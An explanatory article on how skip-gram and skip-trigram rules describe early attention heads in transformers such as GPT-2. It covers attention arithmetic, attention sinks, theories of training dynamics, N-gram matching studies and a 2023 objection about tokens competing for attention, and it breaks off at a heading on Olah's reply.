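# Skip-gram rules as explanations of early attention heads in transformers

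## What an attention head computes

A skip-gram rule describes part of a language model's behaviour in the form "if token A appeared earlier and the current token is B, then token C is more likely to come next". Since 2021, researchers have used such rules to describe attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from one place in a text to another. The rules best describe heads in the first few layers, because their input is little more than the tokens themselves. Judging how much of a head's behaviour a list of these rules can reproduce requires understanding the arithmetic inside the head, most of which can be shown with a three-token example.

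### From text to scores for the next token

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the work on these rules, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A common word usually has its own token, while rarer words are split into pieces. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Libertarian", which is split into "Liber" and "tarian".

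The model has a learned vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's embedding (768 numbers in GPT-2 small). GPT-2 adds this to a learned vector for the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream, a running vector at each position to which each later component adds its output. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads that work in parallel, followed by a small feed-forward network, the MLP, that processes each position separately. At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into one logit per vocabulary token. The logits are the model's scores for the next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

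Without attention, the model could use only the current token to predict the next one. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a "zero-layer" transformer, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack"). In a transformer, any information from earlier tokens has to come through an attention head.

### One head, step by step

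The destination token is the token at the current position, i. The head can use information from position i and earlier positions, but not from later ones, because the model has to predict the tokens there. The token at each position j ≤ i is a source token. The head takes vectors x as input and performs the following computation.

1. The head multiplies the destination's vector by a learned matrix to get a query, qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ. With two further matrices it computes a key, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ, and a value, vⱼ = W_V xⱼ, for each source. In GPT-2 small these vectors have d = 64 numbers.
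2. The attention score between destination and source is the dot product of query and key, divided by a constant: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d.
3. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), where m runs over all positions up to i.
4. The head sums the value vectors in proportion to their weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O, and adds it to the residual stream at position i.

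The matrices W_Q and W_K determine where the head takes information from, and W_V and W_O determine what it passes on. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are completely separable. Once the attention weights are fixed, the output is a linear function of the source vectors, which later made it possible to read one-layer models as tables of skip-trigrams (patterns "A … B C").

The table gives an example for the context "Madrid mostly speaks", with one token per word, and an invented head whose queries and keys have four numbers, so √d = 2. The query at "speaks" is (2, 1, 0, 1). The last column shows what the weights would be if "mostly" had a different key that gave it a score of 2 instead of 0.

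| Source token | Key | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Weight if "mostly" scores 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | (2, 1, 0, −1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| mostly | (0, 1, 2, −1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0.422 |
| speaks | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 0.155 |

Suppose that full attention to "Madrid" would add 3 to the logit for "Spanish", and that attention to the other two tokens has no effect on it. The head then adds 0.665 × 3, or about 2.0, which multiplies the odds of "Spanish" against any token whose logit the head doesn't change by about 7.4. With the higher score for "mostly", the head adds only 1.27, and the factor drops to about 3.6. The score between "speaks" and "Madrid" is still 2, but "mostly" takes up more of the attention.

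In any softmax, if the score of source m rises by a small amount, the weight of every other source j falls by that amount times aᵢⱼaᵢₘ, so those with the largest weights lose the most. The ratio between any two of those other weights doesn't change, because it depends only on the difference between their scores (0.665 to 0.245 and 0.422 to 0.155 are both 2.72 to 1). The weights as a whole also depend only on differences between scores, so scores of 12, 10 and 11 would give exactly the weights in the fifth column.

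In GPT-2, queries and keys each include a bias, a learned vector that the head adds regardless of the input. Kamoda and colleagues show that the key bias is "completely meaningless" because it shifts all the scores for a given destination equally, and the softmax cancels the shift. The query bias does not cancel, and it gives each source a bonus or penalty that depends only on the source.

### Why the first layer is special

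Before the vectors reach the heads of any layer, GPT-2 applies layer normalisation to them. For each vector this step subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by learned gains and adds learned offsets. Everything except the division is a fixed transformation that one can merge into the head's own matrices on paper without changing the result. With that done, the input to a first-layer head at position i is simply

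xᵢ = (eᵢ + pᵢ) / σᵢ

where eᵢ is the embedding of the token at position i, pᵢ the vector for the position itself, and σᵢ the standard deviation of their sum. If one writes W for the combined query and key matrices and b for the effect of the query bias, the score (before the division by √d) multiplies out into the six terms of Kamoda and colleagues:

sᵢⱼ = (eᵢWeⱼ + pᵢWpⱼ + pᵢWeⱼ + eᵢWpⱼ) / σᵢσⱼ + (b·eⱼ + b·pⱼ) / σⱼ

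This expression uses only two tokens and their positions from the text. Anyone with the weights can therefore compute a first-layer score for any pair of tokens without running the model.

Kamoda and colleagues did so for GPT-2, and the first term alone gives readable results. In one first-layer head, the highest-scoring source for the destination "iens" is " sap", as in "sapiens". For " Jackson", the same head gives high scores to " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". The head seems to help reassemble words and names that the tokeniser has split. The purely positional terms give higher scores to nearby sources, whatever the tokens are.

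The separation is imperfect because σ depends on token and position together, so even the token-with-token term shifts somewhat with position. Kamoda and colleagues found that this matters in practice and traced the high first-layer score of a text's first token to it. The toy models that Elhage and colleagues trained avoid the problem because they add positional information only when forming queries and keys. The first layer's input therefore depends on the token alone, and one can normalise the whole embedding table just once.

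In the first layer, an attention head's score for a pair of tokens depends only on those two tokens. The attention weight still depends on every token so far, because the softmax normalizes over all of them.

From the second layer on, the scores are no longer this simple either. The vector at "speaks" contains information that the twelve first-layer heads copied from earlier positions, plus the output of the first MLP. This makes induction heads possible, as Elhage and colleagues describe. A first-layer head copies information about the previous token into each position. A second-layer head then compares the current token with that copied information, and so attends to the token that followed the current token's last appearance. If "Mr Dursley" occurred earlier and the text has reached "Mr" again, the head attends to "Dursley" and raises its logit. The score between these two positions depends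 on a third token, the earlier "Mr", so a rule in terms of tokens would have to include it.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between first-layer rules, which translate directly into token patterns, and rules for deeper layers, which grow longer and more complex even in a model without MLPs. Partly for this reason, much of the later work replaces tokens with learned features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors.

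### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the attention has to go somewhere even when no source matches the query. In trained models it very often goes to the first position. Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021 that heads use certain tokens as a "default or resting position", and that these tokens have small value vectors, so attending to them moves little information. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) named such tokens attention sinks.

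Their experiments show that the model needed a sink at the start of the text, but the sink's content mattered little. They ran Llama-2-13B, a model from Meta, on a long book while keeping only the most recent 1,024 tokens available to its heads. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020 instead, it was 5.40. With four line breaks in place of the original first tokens, it was 5.60.

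*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink in GPT-2 small to the first position's position vector, the first MLP and the query bias described above. In the fourth to eleventh layers, tokens in the second half of a 40-token text give the first position an average weight of 0.563. Erasing the embedding of the token there barely changes this weight (0.561), but giving it the second position's position vector reduces it to 0.017. The first MLP turns the first position's vector into one with a few extremely large entries. The query bias in most later heads lines up with those entries, which gives the first position a large bonus from every destination.

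The first MLP comes after the first attention layer, so this particular mechanism cannot affect first-layer heads. This is consistent with the weaker sinks that Ran-Milo and colleagues report in the first three layers, and with Xiao and colleagues' attention maps for Llama-2-7B, where the bottom two layers mostly attend to recent tokens. Early heads can still have a default position, since layer normalisation produces high first-token scores in GPT-2's first layer.

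It is less clear why training produces sinks. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, attribute them at least partly to the softmax. When they replaced it with a function that scores each source separately, without requiring the scores to sum to one, no sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful because they keep heads from mixing information across positions too much. In their experiments, a sink still formed at the first token when models were trained without a special start-of-text token, but it was slightly weaker.

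A sink acts as a threshold for skip-gram rules. Suppose a start token with a score of 4 and no effect on any logit comes before "Madrid mostly speaks". The weight on "Madrid" falls from 0.665 to 0.11, and the head adds 0.34 to the logit for "Spanish" instead of 2.0. If "Madrid" had a score of 6, its weight would be 0.87 despite the sink. A pair with a moderately positive score can therefore look like a rule but have almost no effect when the model runs.

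### Where the word "skip-gram" comes from

The term "skip-gram" is older than transformers. An n-gram is a run of n adjacent words, and n-gram models predict text from counts of these runs. Most possible runs never occur in any corpus. One remedy is to count sequences with gaps as well, so that "strong black coffee" also yields "strong coffee". *A Closer Look at Skip-gram Modelling* (Guthrie, Allison and colleagues, 2006) tested skip-grams with one to four skipped words by measuring how many of the ordinary n-grams in new documents they covered.

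The term "skip-gram" took on a second meaning in 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues introduced a "continuous skip-gram model" in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. The model takes one word and predicts the words within a certain distance before and after it. A second paper of theirs from that year, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, states the objective as maximising the average log probability of those neighbours. The purpose of the predictions was to learn a good vector for each word. Elhage and colleagues credit Mikolov's term as the inspiration for their "skip-trigram".

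In the usage for attention heads, a skip-gram still has a gap between tokens, but most of the rest of the definition changes. It consists of an earlier source token, the current destination token, and an effect on the prediction of the next token, always in that order. The gap between source and destination can be as long as the model's context allows. Researchers read these patterns out of the weights of an existing model rather than counting them in a corpus or training a model to predict them. Unlike a corpus count, an attention score can't be interpreted by itself, because its effect depends on the other scores in the context. In the example, "Madrid … speaks" had a score of 2 both with and without a sink, but its effect on "Spanish" was 0.34 with the sink and 2.0 without it.

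## 2021: One-layer models read as tables of skip-trigrams

In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published an analysis of transformers so small that their attention heads can be read as lookup tables. The simplest of these models with attention had a single layer of heads and no MLP. Multiplying such a model's weights together in advance gives two tables per head, both indexed by tokens. The skip-trigram "Madrid … speaks Spanish" corresponds to one large entry in each table.

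### From weights to tables

At the end of a one-layer model, the residual stream at position i contains the embedding of the current token plus the outputs of all the heads. The unembedding matrix W_U is linear, so it acts on each of these parts separately, and the logits become a sum:

logitsᵢ = W_U eᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ aʰᵢⱼ W_U W_Oʰ W_Vʰ eⱼ

Here h runs over the heads and j over the positions up to i. Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because each term follows one path from an input token to the output. They leave out biases and the rescaling in layer normalisation, and they treat positions separately.

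Each embedding e is one column of the embedding matrix W_E. Replacing e with the whole matrix turns each term into a table that covers every token in the vocabulary. The same substitution works for the attention scores.

| Table | Formula | What an entry gives |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path | W_U W_E | Effect of the current token on the logit of a possible next token |
| QK table (one per head) | W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E / √d | Attention score between a destination token and a source token |
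| OV table (one per head) | W_U W_O W_V W_E | Effect of a source token, at full attention, on the logit of a possible next token |

The direct path is the same as the zero-layer transformer, so it can only represent bigram statistics (which token tends to follow which). The heads also predict some of these statistics, and the direct path tends to represent those the heads miss, often pairs like "Barack Obama" that don't follow from general grammatical rules.

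One can read the QK and OV tables separately because a head's output is linear once its attention weights are fixed. The QK table affects the output only through those weights, and the OV table gives each source token's contribution to the logits per unit of attention.

Elhage and colleagues found skip-trigrams by picking a source token, then looking up the destination tokens with the highest scores for it in the QK table and the next tokens whose logits it raises most in the OV table. The source token, any one of those destination tokens, and any one of those next tokens form a skip-trigram. In the example "Madrid mostly speaks", the score of 2 between "speaks" and "Madrid" is a QK entry, and the effect of 3 on "Spanish" is an OV entry. The head added about 2.0 to the logit for "Spanish". If the direct path added 0.5 for "Spanish" after "speaks", and no other head had an effect, the logit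 would be 2.5.

### Billions of entries from 200,000 weights

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a QK or OV table has 50,000², or 2.5 billion, entries. A table with a separate entry for every possible skip-trigram would have 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴. A head in GPT-2 small, or in most of the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, has four matrices of 64 × 768 weights. That is 196,608 weights in total, or one for about every 640 million possible skip-trigrams. The embedding and unembedding matrices add 38.4 million weights each, but all twelve heads share them.

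A head can't store each skip-trigram separately because neither of its tables has an entry for a combination of three tokens. The QK table relates the source token to the destination token, and the OV table relates the source token to the next token. The effect of a skip-trigram is the product of an attention weight and an OV entry.

The two tables can't take arbitrary values either. Every score in the QK table is a dot product of a query and a key with 64 numbers each, so the table has a rank of at most 64. All 50,000 of its rows are therefore weighted sums of the same 64 rows. The OV table has the same limit because the head's output is computed from value vectors of 64 numbers.

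As a result, tokens with similar embeddings get similar rows. In Kamoda and colleagues' example from GPT-2, " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael" all score highly as sources for " Jackson". The head could produce these scores without storing three separate facts if first names share a direction that the query for " Jackson" matches. This lets a head cover pairs of tokens that rarely or never occurred together in training, but it also makes it harder for the head to treat one token differently from others with similar embeddings.

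### What the tables contained

Most heads in the one-layer models devoted much of their capacity to copying. In the OV table of such a head, a source token raises its own logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. In the QK table, the source token scores highly with destination tokens that it could plausibly follow. The head thus repeats an earlier word, but only where it fits. For example, one set of entries makes "lambda" more likely after a dollar sign and a backslash if "lambda" has already occurred, which helps with mathematical documents written in LaTeX. Another set does something similar for "nbsp", the HTML code for a non-breaking space.

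Elhage and colleagues describe this copying as a very primitive form of in-context learning, a model's ability to adapt to the text it is given. A copying head relies on general statistics about which tokens can follow which, and it can't look up what followed the current token earlier in the same text. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) reports that one-layer models fail to predict these text-specific bigrams reliably, while two-layer models succeed by forming induction heads.

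Some copying heads partly specialised in words that the tokeniser splits. The tokeniser usually merges a space into the start of the following word, so " Ralph" is one token. Without the space, for example after an opening quotation mark, the name splits into "R" and "alph". At "R", these heads attend to earlier tokens that could be the complete word, such as " Ralph", and raise the logit of "alph". In this special case, a one-layer model can behave somewhat like an induction head.

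Other entries are harder to interpret without specific knowledge. "Israel … K" makes "nes" more likely, which makes sense because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing puzzling skip-trigrams into a search engine and looking at the autocompletions.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also uses the eigenvalues of the OV table to measure copying automatically, without going through billions of entries. An eigenvector of this table is a weighted combination of tokens such that, if the head attends to it, each token's logit changes by the token's weight times the eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue therefore means, roughly, that a group of tokens raises its own logits. Random matrices have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones. In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had eigenvalues positive enough to indicate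 significant copying, and inspection of the tables supported this.

Computing the OV table's eigenvalues is fast because the table has low rank. It is the product of a 50,000 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 50,000 matrix. Multiplying these in the opposite order gives a 64 × 64 matrix with the same non-zero eigenvalues.

But a head can pass this test without copying every token. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B. Attention to A adds 4 to A's logit and −2 to B's, and attention to B adds 3 to A's logit and −1 to B's. The eigenvalues of this table are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attention to B lowers B's logit. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the tokens' effects on their own logits (here 4 − 1 = 3), so positive eigenvalues show only that a head copies on average.

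Elhage and colleagues tried other measures, such as how often a random token raises its own logit more than any other logit. These also suggested copying, but none seemed fully robust. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as copying. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that pick up gender, number or tense from nearby words, which is copying in some sense even though no individual token reappears.

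A QK table indexed by tokens is of little use for the few heads that attended mainly by position. One such head attended to the current token or the one before it. The toy models can do this because they add sinusoidal position vectors when forming queries and keys. Shifting by a given number of positions rotates these vectors by fixed angles, so the query and key matrices can select a distance by applying the matching rotation. Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which build the rotation directly into queries and keys. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) studies positional heads in three open models with rotary embeddings (Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct) and attributes their attention pattern mainly to those embeddings and the low rank of the query and key matrices.

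### Why "keep in mind" also produces "keep in bay"

The separation into two tables has a side effect that Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram bug. They compare a head to a function of three variables that has to take the form

f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) · f₂(a, c)

where a is the source, b the destination and c the next token. Suppose a head learns both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The destinations "in" and "at" must then both attend to "keep", and "keep" must raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay". Nothing in the head links "in" to "mind" in particular.

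With invented attention weights of 0.5 from "in" and 0.4 from "at", and OV entries of 3 for "mind" and 2.5 for "bay", the head adds the following to the logits:

| Context | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| keep … at | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The head raises "keep … in bay" more than "keep … at bay", one of the phrases it was supposed to learn. Other numbers could change that, but the ratio between the boosts for "mind" and "bay" would still be the same after both prepositions. Here, the boost for "mind" is 1.2 times the boost for "bay", whatever the attention weights are. This is true even though f₁ is not strictly a function of two tokens, since other tokens in the text compete for the same attention (the basis of an objection raised in 2023).

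Other parts of the model can partly correct the bug. The direct path could make "bay" less likely after "in", but it would do so in every text, even those without "keep". A second head could handle "keep … at bay" instead, but that would displace something else the head might do. Elhage and colleagues think accepting the bug is probably worthwhile for the model on balance. They often found such bugs, although they acknowledge choosing slightly more interesting examples for publication. They didn't measure how much the bugs reduced prediction accuracy, and presumed that other effects would partly hide them in larger models.

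Readers need some knowledge of English to recognise "keep … in bay" as an error. It has the same status in the weights as "keep … in mind", so an accurate list of what the head does would have to include both.

### Limits of reading the tables

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that a one-layer model is still hard to understand when it is written out as tables. They call the model a "compressed Chinese room", after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing the language. Multiplying out the weights decompresses the rules and leaves "a giant pile of cards". They compare the result to a giant linear regression or a large database. Its algorithm is no mystery, but it is too big for anyone to keep in mind as a whole.

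Even individual entries in the QK table are hard to interpret, because only differences between scores for the same destination matter. A score of 12 in one row can mean less attention than a score of 3 in another. Elhage and colleagues see no clearly right way to normalise the rows. Subtracting each row's average, for example, would compare a source with the whole vocabulary, but in a real text attention is divided only among the tokens present. The problem also affects their search for skip-trigrams, since picking the highest-scoring destinations for a given source means comparing scores across rows.

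A head may also have an entry of zero for a useful skip-trigram because another head already attends to the same token and has the same effect. The same problem arises in regressions with correlated variables, where the coefficient of one variable depends on which others are included. A zero entry in one head's tables is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the association.

The biggest restriction is that the model has no MLPs. In a standard transformer, MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters, and much of what a first-layer head writes into the residual stream passes through MLPs and later heads before it affects the logits. The head's QK table can still be read the same way, though position and normalisation complicate the reading, but its OV table covers only the part of the head's effect that reaches the logits directly.

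### Why training produces such tables

Elhage and colleagues read the tables of trained models. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) derived how gradient descent fills in these tables in *Scan and Snap*. They considered a single attention head and treated the entries of its QK and OV tables as the parameters, all starting at zero. This removes the limit on the tables' rank and makes the equations tractable.

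Tian and colleagues' data consist of long texts in which the next token determines both the current token and how often every other token occurs. Suppose that every text ends in "speaks" and that the next token is either "Spanish" or "French". "Madrid" occurs only in texts that continue with "Spanish", and "Paris" only in texts that continue with "French", while "mostly" occurs in both. They call tokens like "Madrid" and "Paris" distinct and tokens like "mostly" common.

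They proved that the attention scores of distinct tokens rise during training. If there is only one common token, its score falls (with several, this requires further conditions). Training quickly links "Madrid" with "Spanish" and "Paris" with "French" in the OV table. Attention to "mostly" does little to distinguish "Spanish" from "French" and takes weight away from the city names, which do distinguish them. Gradient descent therefore shifts attention from "mostly" to the names.

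Frequency decides between distinct tokens. Suppose "Prado" also occurs only in the Spanish texts, but half as often as "Madrid". At the start all scores are zero, so "Madrid" receives twice as much attention in total simply because there are more copies of it. If R is the ratio between the two totals and Δz is the amount by which the score of "Madrid" has risen, Tian and colleagues showed that

R² − 1 = (R₀² − 1) · exp(2Δz)

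where R₀ is the ratio at the start. With R₀ = 2, a rise of 1 in the score brings R to about 4.8. An initial advantage in frequency thus grows, and the head gradually drops the rarer clues. This is the "scan" of the title.

This slows down sharply after about 2K ln(M)/η steps, where K is the number of possible next tokens, M is the vocabulary size and η is the learning rate of the OV table. Without the slowdown, all the attention would end up on one token. The attention pattern then changes so slowly that it looks frozen, which is the "snap". By this point the model predicts the training examples well, so little error is left to drive further changes. The derivation of the slowdown relies on approximations and a simplified case with one common token.

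The theory may explain why the 2021 tables contain so much copying. A word that has occurred in a text is more likely to occur again, so an earlier " Ralph" is often the most distinctive clue that " Ralph" comes next. The theory also allows skip-trigrams that share a source token. Tian and colleagues sketch an extension to models with a direct path, in which a token only has to be distinctive among texts with the same current token. "Keep" can then be a clue for "mind" after "in" even though it's also a clue for "bay" after "at".

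The theory makes strong assumptions: no positional information, very long texts, and an OV table that learns much faster than the QK table. In a small synthetic test with 30 tokens and two possible next tokens, trained using gradient descent with momentum, attention concentrated on the most frequent distinct tokens, as the theory predicts. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, the head settled on different subsets of distinct tokens depending on the learning rate, which the theory doesn't cover. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, first-layer attention became sparse and then froze in both a one-layer and a three-layer model. This is consistent with scanning and snapping, but sparse attention alone doesn't prove that attention settled on the most distinctive tokens.

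Later work has relaxed several of these assumptions. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier theories, including that of Tian and colleagues, for unrealistic architectures. Its model still has no MLPs and still gives every pair of tokens its own parameter, but it includes relative positions, a residual stream and any fixed number of layers. Im, Oh and colleagues trained it on natural text. They derived formulas for the weights early in training by approximating the gradients by their leading terms. The formulas use statistics that one can count in the corpus.

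For a one-layer model, these formulas describe the tables directly. The direct path starts out as a table of bigram frequencies. Multiplying the formulas' value and output matrices gives the OV table, which links a source token to the tokens that tend to appear later in the same text, and to tokens interchangeable with those. Two tokens are interchangeable if they tend to follow the same words, as "car" and "truck" do. The QK table combines the same kinds of statistics.

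The formulas also imply that after s steps at a small learning rate η, the direct path has grown in proportion to ηs, the value matrix to about (ηs)² and the QK table to about (ηs)⁴. Attention therefore lags far behind at first, even though all the weights have the same learning rate. This gives some support to the earlier assumption that the OV table learns first. The proof covers only the beginning of training, but Im and colleagues report that the weights of a trained attention-only model matched the formulas closely for longer.

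### How often N-gram rules match a whole model

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) studied how much of a complete language model's behaviour simple token patterns can describe, which neither the tables nor the theories of training show. Nguyen compared a model's predictions with counts from its training data, without using its weights.

His rules use up to seven of the most recent tokens. A rule can keep each token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. He chose these operations to loosely imitate attention. For the context "the tired dog", one rule looks up what followed "the tired dog" in the training data. Another drops "tired" and looks up what followed "the dog". A third replaces "tired" with a wildcard and looks up what followed "the", any one token, and "dog". The rule's prediction is the relative frequency with which each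 token followed the pattern. With seven tokens of context there are 378 different rules.

Nguyen trained a 12-layer model with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. For each position in 100 new stories (about 22,000 tokens), he selected the rule whose predicted distribution was closest to the model's and checked whether the rule and the model had the same most likely token. The table gives the percentage of positions where they agreed.

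| Rules available | 1 token of context | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only (ordinary N-grams) | 30.0 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| Keep or drop | 30.0 | 53.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| Keep, drop or wildcard | 30.0 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 78.0 |
| One fixed procedure (longest match) | 30.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 56.7 |

A different measure of closeness raised the best figure to 79%. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on Wikipedia, it was 68%.

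These numbers are easy to over-interpret, because Nguyen chose the best rule for each position after seeing the model's prediction. The last row of the table is for a single procedure without this advantage. It always looks up the longest run of recent tokens that occurs in the training data, and it agrees with the model only 56.7% of the time. Nguyen says explicitly that his rules describe predictions but don't explain them, since explaining them would require predicting in advance which rule applies.

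A large enough set of rules could also match the model's top token trivially. To check for this, Nguyen measured how much probability one would have to move to turn the rule's distribution into the model's. The average fell from 0.738 with one token of context to 0.274 with seven. More complex rules therefore approximate the model better, but even the best one typically misplaces more than a quarter of the probability.

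Allowing rules to drop tokens or leave gaps raised agreement by 12.4 points over ordinary N-grams with the same seven tokens of context, and for skip-grams this difference matters more than the highest score. Patterns with gaps therefore capture something about the model that unbroken runs of tokens miss. They are still not skip-trigrams in the 2021 sense, because a wildcard stands for exactly one token and the source can be at most seven tokens back. It is also unclear from the counts whether any particular head implements such a pattern.

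Nguyen also tracked how closely the model's predictions matched the rules during training. The predictions first moved closer to all the rules, then away from the simple ones while still approaching those with six or seven tokens of context. This broadly agrees with the later finding by Im and colleagues that models learn bigrams first.

Transformers are not necessarily good at storing N-gram tables. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) tested this on artificial languages and found that transformers did worse than count-based methods when the next-symbol probabilities were arbitrary. This would be expected if their strength is compression, because an arbitrary table has no regularities to exploit.

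Nguyen thought the best language models of 2024 clearly went well beyond N-gram rules, for example by writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. He speculated that a similar approach might still work for them if the rules referred to categories of tokens with similar uses instead of individual tokens, but he left open whether a correct and reasonably short set of such rules exists.

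## 2023: The objection that tokens compete for attention

Elhage and colleagues described a one-layer attention-only transformer as an ensemble of bigrams and skip-trigrams that one can read from the weights without running the model. In 2023, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that this description is false as a mathematical claim. A skip-trigram involves only one earlier token, so it can't express how earlier tokens compete for a head's attention.

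The 2021 paper acknowledged in a footnote that an attention weight technically depends on every source token so far. But it did not return to the point, and it said it would "rigorously show" the correspondence between one-layer models and skip-trigrams. Shlegeris built a small task to demonstrate that the difference matters.

### A task that no list of skip-trigrams can solve

Shlegeris's task has only four possible texts: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model sees the first three letters and has to predict the fourth. The answer is the exclusive-or of two statements, "the first letter is A" and "the second letter is D". It is T if exactly one of them is true, and F otherwise.

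A list of skip-trigrams predicts by addition. When the current letter is Q, each earlier letter contributes a fixed amount to the logits of T and F. Let a, b, c and d be the amounts by which the letters A, B, C and D favour T over F, and let q be the contribution of Q itself. To get all four texts right, the list needs

a + c + q > 0 (for ACQT)
a + d + q < 0 (for ADQF)
b + c + q < 0 (for BCQF)
b + d + q > 0 (for BDQT)

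Adding the first and last lines gives a + b + c + d + 2q > 0. Adding the middle two gives a + b + c + d + 2q < 0. No numbers satisfy both, so every list gets at least one text wrong. Shlegeris lets a skip-trigram also specify the position of the earlier letter, but that doesn't help here, since A and B always occur first and C and D always second.

### How two heads solve it

A one-layer transformer with two heads can solve the task. Shlegeris used attention scores of ±100,000 to make the attention all-or-nothing, but scores of ±5 are enough. The table gives each letter's attention score when the destination is Q, and the letter's effect on the logits when it receives full attention.

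| Source | Score in head 1 | Effect in head 1 | Score in head 2 | Effect in head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | none | 5 | none |
| B | 5 | none | −5 | none |
| C | 0 | T + 4 | 0 | F + 4 |
| D | 0 | F + 4 | 0 | T + 4 |
| Q | −5 | none | −5 | none |

If the text starts with B, head 1 puts 99.3% of its attention on B and adds almost nothing to any logit. If the text starts with A, head 1 attends to the second letter and gives the answer that is correct after A. Head 2 does the reverse.

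| Text | Head 1's weight on second letter | Head 2's weight on second letter | Added to T | Added to F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | 0.987 | 0.007 | 3.95 | 0.03 |
| ADQ | 0.987 | 0.007 | 0.03 | 3.95 |
| BCQ | 0.007 | 0.987 | 0.03 | 3.95 |
| BDQ | 0.007 | 0.987 | 3.95 | 0.03 |

The correct answer is ahead by 3.92 each time, which gives it a probability of 98% against the other letter.

Someone searching these tables for skip-trigrams would find "C … Q T" and "D … Q F" in head 1, and "C … Q F" and "D … Q T" in head 2. All four have the same strength, so the combined list favors neither T nor F. A and B have the highest scores and determine which head produces the answer, but they wouldn't be on the list because they don't raise any logit.

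The construction needs two heads. Let D(c) be the direct path's contribution to the logit of a possible next token c, Oⱼ(c) the OV entry for source j, and Z the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all sources. In a model with one head,

logit(c) = D(c) + Σⱼ (exp(sⱼ) / Z) · Oⱼ(c) = (1/Z) · Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) · (Oⱼ(c) + D(c))

Z is the same for every c, so it can't affect which token has the highest logit. Each term of the remaining sum depends on one source, the destination and the next token, as in a skip-trigram. A one-head model's top prediction is therefore always the top prediction of some list of skip-trigrams, and competition only changes how confident the model is. Shlegeris notes that even a single head can express functions that skip-trigrams can't, which is true of its probabilities. A two-head model has two values of Z. Replacing A with B raises one and lowers the other, which can reverse the ranking.

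### Longer rules, and a head that switches itself off

Four skip-quadgrams such as "A … C … Q T", each with two source tokens, solve the task. But Shlegeris argues that allowing longer rules only postpones the problem. The softmax makes all the attention scores interact at once, so for any fixed n, one-layer models with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can express functions that skip-n-grams can't.

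Extending his example to k letters before the Q shows this. Each letter has two options, and the answer depends on whether the number of "second options" is odd or even. The model has one head for each combination of the first k − 1 letters. That head gives a high score to any letter that contradicts its combination, and such letters have no effect on the logits. Only the head whose combination matches attends to the last letter and produces the answer. This takes 2^(k−1) heads, and no sum of rules that each look at fewer than k letters gets every case right. A real model couldn't have enough heads for long combinations, but the exclusive-or needs only two, and Shlegeris thought that training would probably find his solution easily.

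He also gave an example closer to real text, a head that mainly attends to nouns in news articles and suggests related nouns. These associations would be unhelpful in a file of Python code, even when the same nouns occur there. To suppress them, the head could attend strongly to Python keywords and write nothing from them. If a noun has a score of 3 and a keyword has a score of 6, one keyword reduces the noun's share of their combined attention to 5%, and five keywords reduce it to 1%. The keywords would work like an attention sink that is present only in some texts. A list of the head's skip-trigrams would include the associations between nouns but not the fact that the head suppresses them in code.

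Shlegeris did not claim that any language model does this. He said that he was uncomfortable assuming, without empirical evidence, that none does.

### Olah's reply: competition between skip-trigrams

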